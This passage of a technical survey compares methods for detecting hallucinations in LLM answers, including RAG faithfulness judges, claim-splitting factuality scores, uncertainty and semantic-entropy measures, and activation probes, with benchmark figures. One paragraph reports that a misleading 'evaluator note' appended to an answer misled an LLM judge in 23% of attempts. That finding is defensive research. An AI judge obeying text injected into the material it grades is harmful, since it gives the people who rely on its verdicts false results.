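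The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58% on these summaries. This score is a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues left out most of the easy cases.

### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

On RAGTruth, small trained models do about as well as a prompted GPT-4o. The larger LettuceDetect model scores an F1 of 0.79 on whole answers and its successor scores 0.82, while Datadog's judge, which uses GPT-4o, scores 0.81. However, both small models were trained on RAGTruth's training set. On errors in program code, the successor scored an F1 of 0.60 for identifying which characters were wrong, compared with 0.17 for LettuceDetect and 0.22 for the best large judge not trained for the task. The successor's training data included similar artificial code errors, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with how the researchers made them.

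*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several detector designs on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. The paper's own detector is a probe that uses the activations a separate model produces while processing the document and the answer.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | Not comparable |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | Not comparable |
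| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Probe and LettuceDetect averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

MiniCheck's accuracy depends a lot on how a developer uses it. Rathmayr and colleagues gave it whole answers, and its AUROC was low, no higher than 0.61 on any of the three tasks. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted research assistant, reports that MiniCheck scored 0.95 on RAGTruth's question answering task, and 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two, when it judged one claim at a time. That test used only 120 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but MiniCheck was trained on single claims and probably works best on them.

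The most recent comparison of larger judges is *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which tests a commercial system that Hobbs and Hinson's own company sells. In mid-November 2026, the five best published systems on LLM-AggreFact scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five were "decision models", a type of model released in 2026 that answers a closed question with a probability and generates no text. GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general frontier LLM, scored 79.51%, against 79.45% for the best of the five. That gap is 0.06 points, but one dataset in the benchmark has only 57 unsupported claims, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by about 0.08 points.

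The systems differ much more in the kind of mistake they make. Hobbs and Hinson ran all of them on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| System | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

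These differences matter when most claims are sound. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. At the rates in the table, the frontier LLM would catch about 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag 193 sound claims. Decision model A would catch 34 and wrongly flag 100. With either model, most of the flags that staff have to review would be wrong.

Newer models are not always better judges. In *InFi-Check* (2026), when models had to name the type of error in a text, GPT-5 correctly identified only 41% of the error-free texts, compared with 85% for the older GPT-4o. When they only had to say whether a text contained an error, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 76.5% against 74.4%. How well small trained checkers compare with general-purpose models also depends on the material. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the small checker ClearCheck scored 87 on summaries of CNN news, against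 77 for OpenAI's o3-mini, but on summaries of media interviews it scored 74 against o3-mini's 87.

In GauntletScore, the two decision models, which are cheaper to run than the frontier LLM, settled a fifth of the claims without it, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested similar setups, in which a decision model runs before an LLM judge, on answers that people had graded. On most of the test sets, these setups matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. When the decision model had to apply a whole rubric at once, they did so on only four of nine test sets.

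### Evidence spread across a document

The claim "Your 30-day limit has passed" is supported only if the purchase date, today's date and the refund terms together show that it's true. If these are in three different places, comparing the claim with one sentence at a time can't confirm it. MiniCheck is trained to combine evidence within a passage, but Tang and colleagues point out that their test data didn't require combining evidence from distant passages or separate documents.

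Long documents lower accuracy even for detectors that read the whole document at once. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested five detectors on a new set of questions with longer sources. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources over 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) than on short sources.

Checking each sentence of an answer separately can catch more unsupported claims, but it can also reject more supported ones. GauntletScore used this method on summaries of long CNN articles and caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while decision model A caught 21. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while model A accepted 88%. AI agents analyzed a sample of GauntletScore's errors and found that it had often rejected a claim because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial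 missing detail.

### Inferences a reader would accept

Whether some of these "errors" really are errors depends on how much a reader is willing to infer. If a document gives a shop's address as Paris and the answer says the shop is in France, few customers would complain, but RAGTruth would count the addition as a hallucination. FaithBench would classify it as benign.

Judges are inconsistent about such cases. Tamber and colleagues built a judge called FaithJudge, which is given other summaries of the same article along with human annotators' marks on them. With o3-mini as the underlying model, these examples raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 69% to 84%, excluding benign and questionable summaries. But of 84 benign summaries, FaithJudge flagged 34 and passed 50.

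FaithJudge only works when people have already annotated other answers about the same document. Most live services therefore can't use it, but it could suit the shop, whose customers keep asking about the same refund page.

### Missing and mistaken documents

A tool that measures faithfulness as the absence of contradictions can give a high score even when the supplied document is empty. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used such a tool. Answers that a model wrote from retrieved passages scored about 0.90. When the researchers supplied no passages, the score rose to 0.98 because there was nothing to contradict. A rule that requires support would make the opposite error and flag nearly every factual claim.

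Incomplete documents cause false alarms too. Kovács and colleagues found that correct code often mentions functions defined in files the checker wasn't given, and that a checker can't distinguish these functions from invented ones. They therefore looked up the missing definitions and added them to the evidence.

These checks don't help if the document is wrong. Biswas and Vernier state that their judge takes the document as true, and its prompt labels the document "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer". If the shop's refund page is out of date, the judge will flag a correct answer and pass one that repeats the old policy.

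A model may detect that a document conflicts with what it learned in training, but not reliably. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) presents a method for weighing evidence against what the model learned. With this method, GPT-4o-mini judged 67% of claims correctly when the evidence was right and 55% when it was wrong. For some documents, such as a shop's refund terms, the training data may contain nothing to compare them with.

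### Verdicts that change with the wording

Rewording the instructions changed the judges' verdicts in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, and it also affects results on RAGTruth. GPT-4o with Datadog's prompt had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.83 there. With a prompt from another company, Patronus AI, it had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.68. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a test of the decision model Jev, reports an AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth for a question specifically about faithfulness and 0.79 for a generic one.

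Small models can fail completely as judges. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether any part of an answer was unsupported, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost never answered "Yes". Probes trained on the same two models' activations scored 0.89 and 0.88, so the activations contained information about the errors that the models' answers did not reflect.

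Irrelevant features of an answer can also sway the verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured this on tasks where a judge picks the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 11% of Jev's verdicts and 16% of those by Microsoft's Decision-1. Both models were also less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate, by 13 and 15 percentage points. Appending a misleading "evaluator note" to an answer misled Jev in 23% of attempts, but in only 5% when Jev worked through a checklist. Because these tasks compared two answers, the rates may not hold when a judge checks an answer against a document. The checklist result does suggest that a form like Datadog's makes a judge harder to manipulate.

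A judge may also be too lenient towards text from its own model family. FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that ranks LLMs by faithfulness, combines the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which limits the effect of any one judge's bias. Voting doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, though. In the FaithJudge experiments, o3-mini alone reached 84%, while a majority vote of o3-mini and three weaker models reached 80%.

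## How are claims checked when no document is supplied?

The shop can give a detector its refund page, but it has no page to supply when a customer asks about Albert Einstein. The detector then has to find evidence itself or rely on what a model learned in training. Suppose the assistant replies, "Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933. He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for relativity. No scientist is more inspiring." Most methods that look for evidence would check this in six steps:

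1. Split the answer into claims. The second sentence becomes "He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics" and "The prize was for relativity". The first also makes two claims, one about the place and one about the year.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "He" becomes "Albert Einstein".
3. Drop anything that nobody can verify, here the remark about inspiration.
4. Search for evidence on the web or in a fixed source such as Wikipedia.
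5. Judge each claim, usually by asking an LLM whether the evidence entails it.
6. Combine the verdicts.

The evidence should support three of the four claims. It should contradict the one about relativity, because the Nobel committee singled out Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. The answer scores 75%.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this approach to check LLM-written biographies against Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its claims that the source supports:

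$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims, $C$ is the source, and the sum adds 1 for each supported claim. A model's FActScore is the average of this value over the answers it gives. Refusals are excluded, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions.

In 2023, human annotators checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found support for 58% of the claims. Supported and unsupported claims appeared together in 40% of the sentences, which is the main argument for checking each claim rather than each sentence.

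The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. But getting someone's profession wrong lowers a biography's score no more than getting a minor award wrong.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. An LLM splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references and decides which claims are worth checking. It can search up to five times for each claim before giving a verdict. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that one claim can take 13 calls: one to rewrite it, one to judge its relevance, five to write queries, five to search, and one for the verdict.

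Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE extract too much. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number", for example. It also extracted four overlapping statements about a Napoleonic museum, so one error could count several times. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. It gives the LLM up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so the LLM can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. VeriScore then runs one search per claim and judges the claim from at most ten results.

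Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove claims that aren't worth verifying.

### Rewarding answers that say enough

Under the simple score, an answer containing one true claim gets 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall term. If an answer has $S$ supported claims out of $N$, and $K$ is the number expected of a complete answer, then

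$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of 0 if $S = 0$. Take an answer with 17 supported and 3 unsupported claims, and let $K = 34$. Precision is 17/20 = 0.85, recall is 17/34 = 0.50, and F1@K is 0.63.

F1@K can reward long answers even when they are less accurate. An answer with 34 supported and 26 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.57, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.72. In VeriScore's tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later version averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to length, since the later version wrote about half as many sentences.

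The choice of $K$ is also somewhat arbitrary. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims extracted from the tested models' answers in each subject area, and these medians ranged from 11 to 32. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. That number is usually smaller, so the same answer can get a higher score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that a median doesn't show how many claims a complete answer needs, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately.

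### How splitting changes the score

To measure the effect of the first step, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, took 6,000 biographies by 12 LLMs and split them in several ways. They kept the evidence and the judging method the same. Four of the splitting methods gave these results:

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
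|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Prompt that splits coarsely | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Prompt that splits very finely | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| Grammatical parser plus LLM | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Most of the spread comes from the parser, which produced claims like "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and even ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4. The three prompts differ by about two points on average, but by almost five for GPT-4. Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. Filtering claims this way raised the averages, but they still ranged from 27.6% to 38.0% across all the splitting methods.

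The way people split text into claims isn't a fixed standard either. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences. The number of claims differed for 66 of the sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

Splitting can also remove a qualifier that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A strict splitter produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", and a search may find a larger figure that includes those departments. VeriScore keeps the qualifiers, but a wrong year makes the whole claim count as unsupported. TriQua stores the main statement and each qualifier separately, so if only the year is wrong, the other two parts still count as supported.

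TriQua improves only slightly on VeriScore. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for VeriScore. Liu and colleagues also noticed that VeriScore sometimes adds details that the original text doesn't contain.

Splitting may not help when the evidence is already available. In another of their tests, where each claim came with its evidence, Qwen3.5-122B scored an F1 of 87.6% when it judged claims whole and 83.5% with TriQua's splitting. A split claim fails if any part fails, so one overly strict verdict rejects the whole claim, although some of the apparent errors came from faulty reference labels. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting gave no consistent gain and cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims lowered accuracy because some of the resulting questions led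 the model away from the main point.

Splitting a claim into parts seems to help when each part gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset. Giving every part the evidence for the whole claim made almost no difference on that dataset, and splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. These results support splitting long answers before searching for evidence, but not splitting a short claim whose source is already available.

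### When the evidence is wrong or missing

A checker may search for the wrong person. FActScore's splitter left pronouns in place, giving claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which is no use as a search query because it doesn't name the person. Rewriting the claim to include a name fixes this, but the rewrite may identify the wrong person. For example, an answer about machine learning might say "Jordan taught at Berkeley", meaning the computer scientist Michael Jordan. If the rewriting step turns this into a claim about the basketball player, the checker can search properly and judge the rewritten claim correctly, yet still reject a true statement.

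Often the search settles nothing. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using the Google results that VeriScore retrieved:

| Human verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 176 |
| Contradicted | 9 |
| Part of the claim unsettled | 128 |
| Sources in conflict | 7 |

VeriScore labels all of the last three groups "unsupported", so only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims were known to be false. It rejected, for example, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. None of the short search excerpts mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, so they couldn't settle the question, though a careful historian might have been able to.

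Sources can also disagree, even within Wikipedia. Min and colleagues found a table crediting the film *Kick* with one award for its debut director, while the text mentioned several. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the evidence conflicts, which is cautious, but a reviewer can't tell from that label that some evidence supported the claim.

Facts also change over time. An answer from last year may correctly name a chief executive who has since left, and today's web pages will contradict it. Belikova and Rykov therefore define factuality relative to the state of the world at a particular time. Wanner and colleagues raise a similar problem with FActScore, since the version of Wikipedia used to check a model may differ from the one the model was trained on. Neither paper measures how many false alarms these mismatches cause.

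### Searching only where it helps

Retrieving more text doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge caught 16% of the unsupported sentences when given ten search results per sentence, 11% with twenty, and 9% with passages from full web pages. Irrelevant text may have interfered with its judgments. When the system rewrote the uncertain parts as new claims and searched again, it caught 52%, but the share of supported sentences that it passed fell from 95% to 89%.

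ElementCheck checks each sentence as a whole unless it looks complicated. An LLM lists the people, places and things in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects. If the links join them all into one group without long chains, the LLM judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each link separately and rejects the sentence if the evidence refutes any of them. If some links remain unsettled, it searches again.

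ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore comes mostly from checking more of the answer. With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck gave a verdict on 87% of the sentences and VeriScore on 56%, while their average balanced accuracy was closer, at 65.2% and 63.7%. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o-mini, on sentences that both had covered, VeriScore was slightly ahead, at 74.4% to 73.8%.

EAVer reduces the number of searches by training one small model to run the whole procedure. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and other models on 1,447 worked examples produced by Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short note on the evidence, which it can reuse for later claims. The Qwen version averages 3 searches per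 answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE.

The confidence ratings are an imperfect guide to when a search is needed. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are often familiar ones that lead to vague searches. A search on "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", for example, returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily confuse the two.

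### How small errors add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and rejects an answer if any claim fails. If the errors are independent, the probability that it flags a completely correct answer of 20 claims is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

To keep the share of error-free answers that are wrongly rejected down to 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims. Requiring two flags before rejecting an answer lowers that share from 64% to 26%, but lets through more answers that contain a single error.

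In practice, a checker's errors aren't fully independent. If it confuses two people called Jordan, it may reject every claim about one of them. False flags are then concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if errors were independent.

Actual error rates can be much higher than 5%. In the ElementCheck tests, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 13% of supported sentences. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 33%, though it also caught more of the unsupported ones (80%, compared with 56%). At the 13% rate, a checker would wrongly flag at least one sentence in about 94% of correct 20-sentence answers if its errors were independent.

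The same errors matter less when researchers want an average score. With a 5% false-positive rate, a correct answer still scores 95% on average, and wrongly accepted claims can offset wrongly rejected ones. In 2023, the automatic version of FActScore closest to human scoring gave ChatGPT's biographies 58.7%, while people gave them 58.3%. Min and colleagues found that a different judge was better at assessing individual claims but overestimated the overall score because it accepted too many claims. A method that ranks models well can therefore be a poor choice for deciding which answers to block.

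### Searching or relying on memory

Asking an LLM whether a claim is true, without giving it evidence, takes much less work than searching, but it worked badly in 2023. Judging from memory, ChatGPT estimated that 90% of the claims in biographies it had written were supported, while human reviewers put the figure at 58%. When given Wikipedia passages to read, it estimated 65%.

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect scientific errors from memory. They took answers from the Reddit forum r/AskScience and had an LLM alter each one by either reversing a statement or swapping a term, such as "your DNA" for "your RNA". Human annotators kept only alterations that were plausible and false, which left 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers.

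When models judged one answer at a time for errors, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and the best model, Gemma-3-27B, 71%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% when it had to choose between the original and the altered version, although that task should have been easier. It located the swapped term in 47% of cases and, when told where the error was, restored the exact original in 28%. When models marked the wrong words, those words were usually unrelated to the error.

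These models are now old, and the labels are imperfect, with pairs of annotators agreeing on about 73% of a sample. The test also treats the original Reddit answers as correct. Still, it shows that a judge can spot bad answers at a rate better than chance without identifying what is wrong with them.

Zheng and colleagues compared newer models with search-based methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled long answers. VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, uses a trained model to extract and judge all claims together. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

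| Checker | Evidence | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Memory | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Memory | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Memory | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | Search | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | Search | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | Search | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | Both | 74.1% | 35.9% |

A strong model working from memory now scores higher than the older search methods. In one test, GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE or VeriScore, both of which also used GPT-4.1. But it accepted more unsupported claims than VeriScore did, and even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of them. The small Qwen model benefited most from search and training.

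The checkers' scores aren't fully comparable, because Zheng and colleagues scored each checker only on claims worded similarly to the human annotators' claims. VeriScore's claims often weren't, so its scores cover a different selection of claims than Claude's or EAVer's.

On a second benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the claims labeled unsupported. *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains that these labels came from VeriScore, so "unsupported" often means only that VeriScore's search found no evidence. If Claude correctly accepted a claim from memory when the search had missed the evidence, the benchmark counted the verdict as an error.

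## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

When a language model invents a date, it may give a different one if asked the same question again. Answering "1933" on one run and "1935" on the next is a warning sign that a detector can find without a reference document or web search. Uncertainty-based detectors estimate how uncertain a model was about an answer from its token probabilities, the confidence it states when asked, or the disagreement among its repeated answers. Probes instead look for signs of error in the model's activations.

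### Token probabilities

The simplest signal is how probable the tokens in the answer were. The usual summary is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. Higher perplexity means the model was less certain. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.38. If all four probabilities were 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.05.

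Averaging over tokens can hide a single improbable token in a long answer. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and an invented date has 0.05, perplexity is 1.08, compared with 1.05 if all 100 tokens had 0.95. A token may also have a low probability because several words would fit. A model may put nearly all its probability on sentences saying that Einstein went to Princeton, but split it between "moved", "emigrated" and "relocated".

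### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which works even when the company running the model provides only text. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues showed GPT-3 could be trained to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Without such training, models are often overconfident.

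Some current models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100. In the easier of two conditions, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

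A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still be poor at detecting errors. A model that is right 83% of the time and always states 83% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Similarly, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better.

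Kadavath and colleagues combined the two signals by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and reading the probability of the token "True". In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues compared a version of this method with asking the model for a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over all 17 datasets, the AUROC on the four main models was between 0.58 and 0.64 for the number and between 0.67 and 0.72 for the true-or-false question.

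### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares a model's answer to a question with other answers from the same model. The idea is that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned well, while an invented detail will change from one answer to the next.

One version uses an entailment classifier. The software generates several more answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then asks the classifier how likely it is that each new answer contradicts each sentence of the original. Suppose the original was "Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933. He won the Nobel Prize for relativity." The probabilities of contradiction might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

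| New answer | "Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933." | "He won the Nobel Prize for relativity." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Li and colleagues give the whole answer the score of its worst sentence, here 0.57. This version can miss an invented detail that the other answers leave out, because an omission isn't a contradiction.

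Another version measures how similar each sentence is to the closest sentence in each new answer. An unmatched detail raises the score, but the measure may rate two sentences that differ only in a date as nearly identical. In OpenHalDet, the similarity version averaged higher than the entailment version on the two smaller Llama models but lower on the two Qwen models.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Suppose a model answers "What did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for?" ten times. Six answers name the photoelectric effect, three name relativity and one names Brownian motion. The shares $p$ of the groups are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

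$$H = -\sum p \ln p = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally.

Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. Differences in wording therefore matter much less, since "moved to Princeton" and "relocated to Princeton" count as one answer. However, "the photoelectric effect, in 1921" entails "the photoelectric effect" but not the reverse, so a strict classifier would put them in separate groups, which would raise the entropy even though both are correct.

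The score describes the question, not any particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.90 whether the customer receives the correct answer or the one about relativity.

If the model answers "relativity" all ten times, there is only one group, with $p = 1$, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. The correct answer, given ten times, would also score 0. The method therefore can't detect an error that the model makes every time, and more samples don't help. It can also raise false alarms. A model asked to name any physicist who won a Nobel Prize could give ten different correct names and get the maximum score.

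### Errors that repeat

Errors that a model repeats across samples appear to make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors which vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while repeated errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of detector in the study detected these repeated errors poorly. Adding a second model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different errors.

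Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether an error survives rewording. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that a model had originally got wrong into three groups, and measured how seven uncertainty-based detectors handled each. These results come from the condition in which one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know":

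| Model's behaviour across the rewordings | Average detector score | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Never right, but admitted doubt at least once | 0.57 | 30.8% |
| Never right and never admitted doubt | 0.42 | 50.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to the group in which the model sometimes admitted doubt, and missed half of the persistent, confident errors. The miss rate for those errors varied between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Detectors that used internal signals did best on the persistent, confident errors.

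Inviting the model to admit doubt also cut the share of persistent, confident errors from 36% to 4% and raised the share with some admitted doubt from 2% to 32%. However, a single "I don't know" among all the variants of a question was enough to move it from the first group to the second, so the model may still have answered most variants confidently.

Coding agents can also repeat their mistakes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at fixing each of 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the projects' tests. On 19 bugs, all five of its fixes failed. The same happened on 33 bugs with Llama 4 Maverick, seven with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

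The failed fixes for the same bug resembled one another, which suggests that the agent kept misreading the problem in the same way. For GPT-5, their average textual similarity was 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different bugs. This comparison is weak because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same part of the program. A better baseline would be the similarity between successful fixes for the same bug.

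Comparing several models would catch only some of these errors. Sixteen bugs produced this repeated failure in just one of the four models, but seven produced it in at least three.

Consistency methods can still work fairly well when a model's errors vary from one answer to the next. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on long chains of reasoning about internet standards. The standards gave the researchers a fixed set of documents to check claims against. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 and SelfCheckGPT 0.71, while none of the other five exceeded 0.53. The researchers kept only questions on which repeated answers met a threshold of agreement, so these scores may not hold for ordinary questions.

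Semantic entropy was also very slow in this test. With 20 samples and a separate check for each claim, a 1,014-token text could take two hours. Some faulty chains had lower entropy than correct ones because the model kept repeating the same false claim.

### Fabrications that follow a fabrication

A long answer can contain several invented details that depend on one another. If the shop's assistant invents a founder called Henry Marsh, the next sentences may describe where Marsh was born and why he opened the shop. The model may have been uncertain when it chose the name, but the name is already in the text when it writes those later sentences.

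*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy in runs of unsupported claims. Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked the claims by searching the web. The table compares the first unsupported claim in each run with those directly after it.

| Model size (parameters) | Entropy, first | Entropy, later | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
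|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Later fabrications were nearly four times as common as first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858), but their entropy was 28–34% lower. A threshold that catches most first fabrications would therefore miss many of the later ones. The ratio of later to first fabrications fell from 6.0 in the smallest model to 2.2 in the largest, so the overall ratio probably overstates the problem for larger models.

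These are all small models. Other experiments in the paper include models of up to 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, but Chakrabarti did not test any frontier model. The comparison also leaves out the entropy of true claims. If their entropy also falls later in an answer, a detector might still rank false claims above true ones.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty rises sharply at the first fabrication and then halves within one token. The gap between its predictions and a stronger model's takes three to five tokens to halve. A detector that uses only the first model's probabilities can't measure that gap, which is an argument for adding a second model or outside evidence.

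### How a probe works

A probe takes the activations for a token and turns them into a probability of error. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$ at one layer of the model, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that faulty tokens score high and sound tokens score low.

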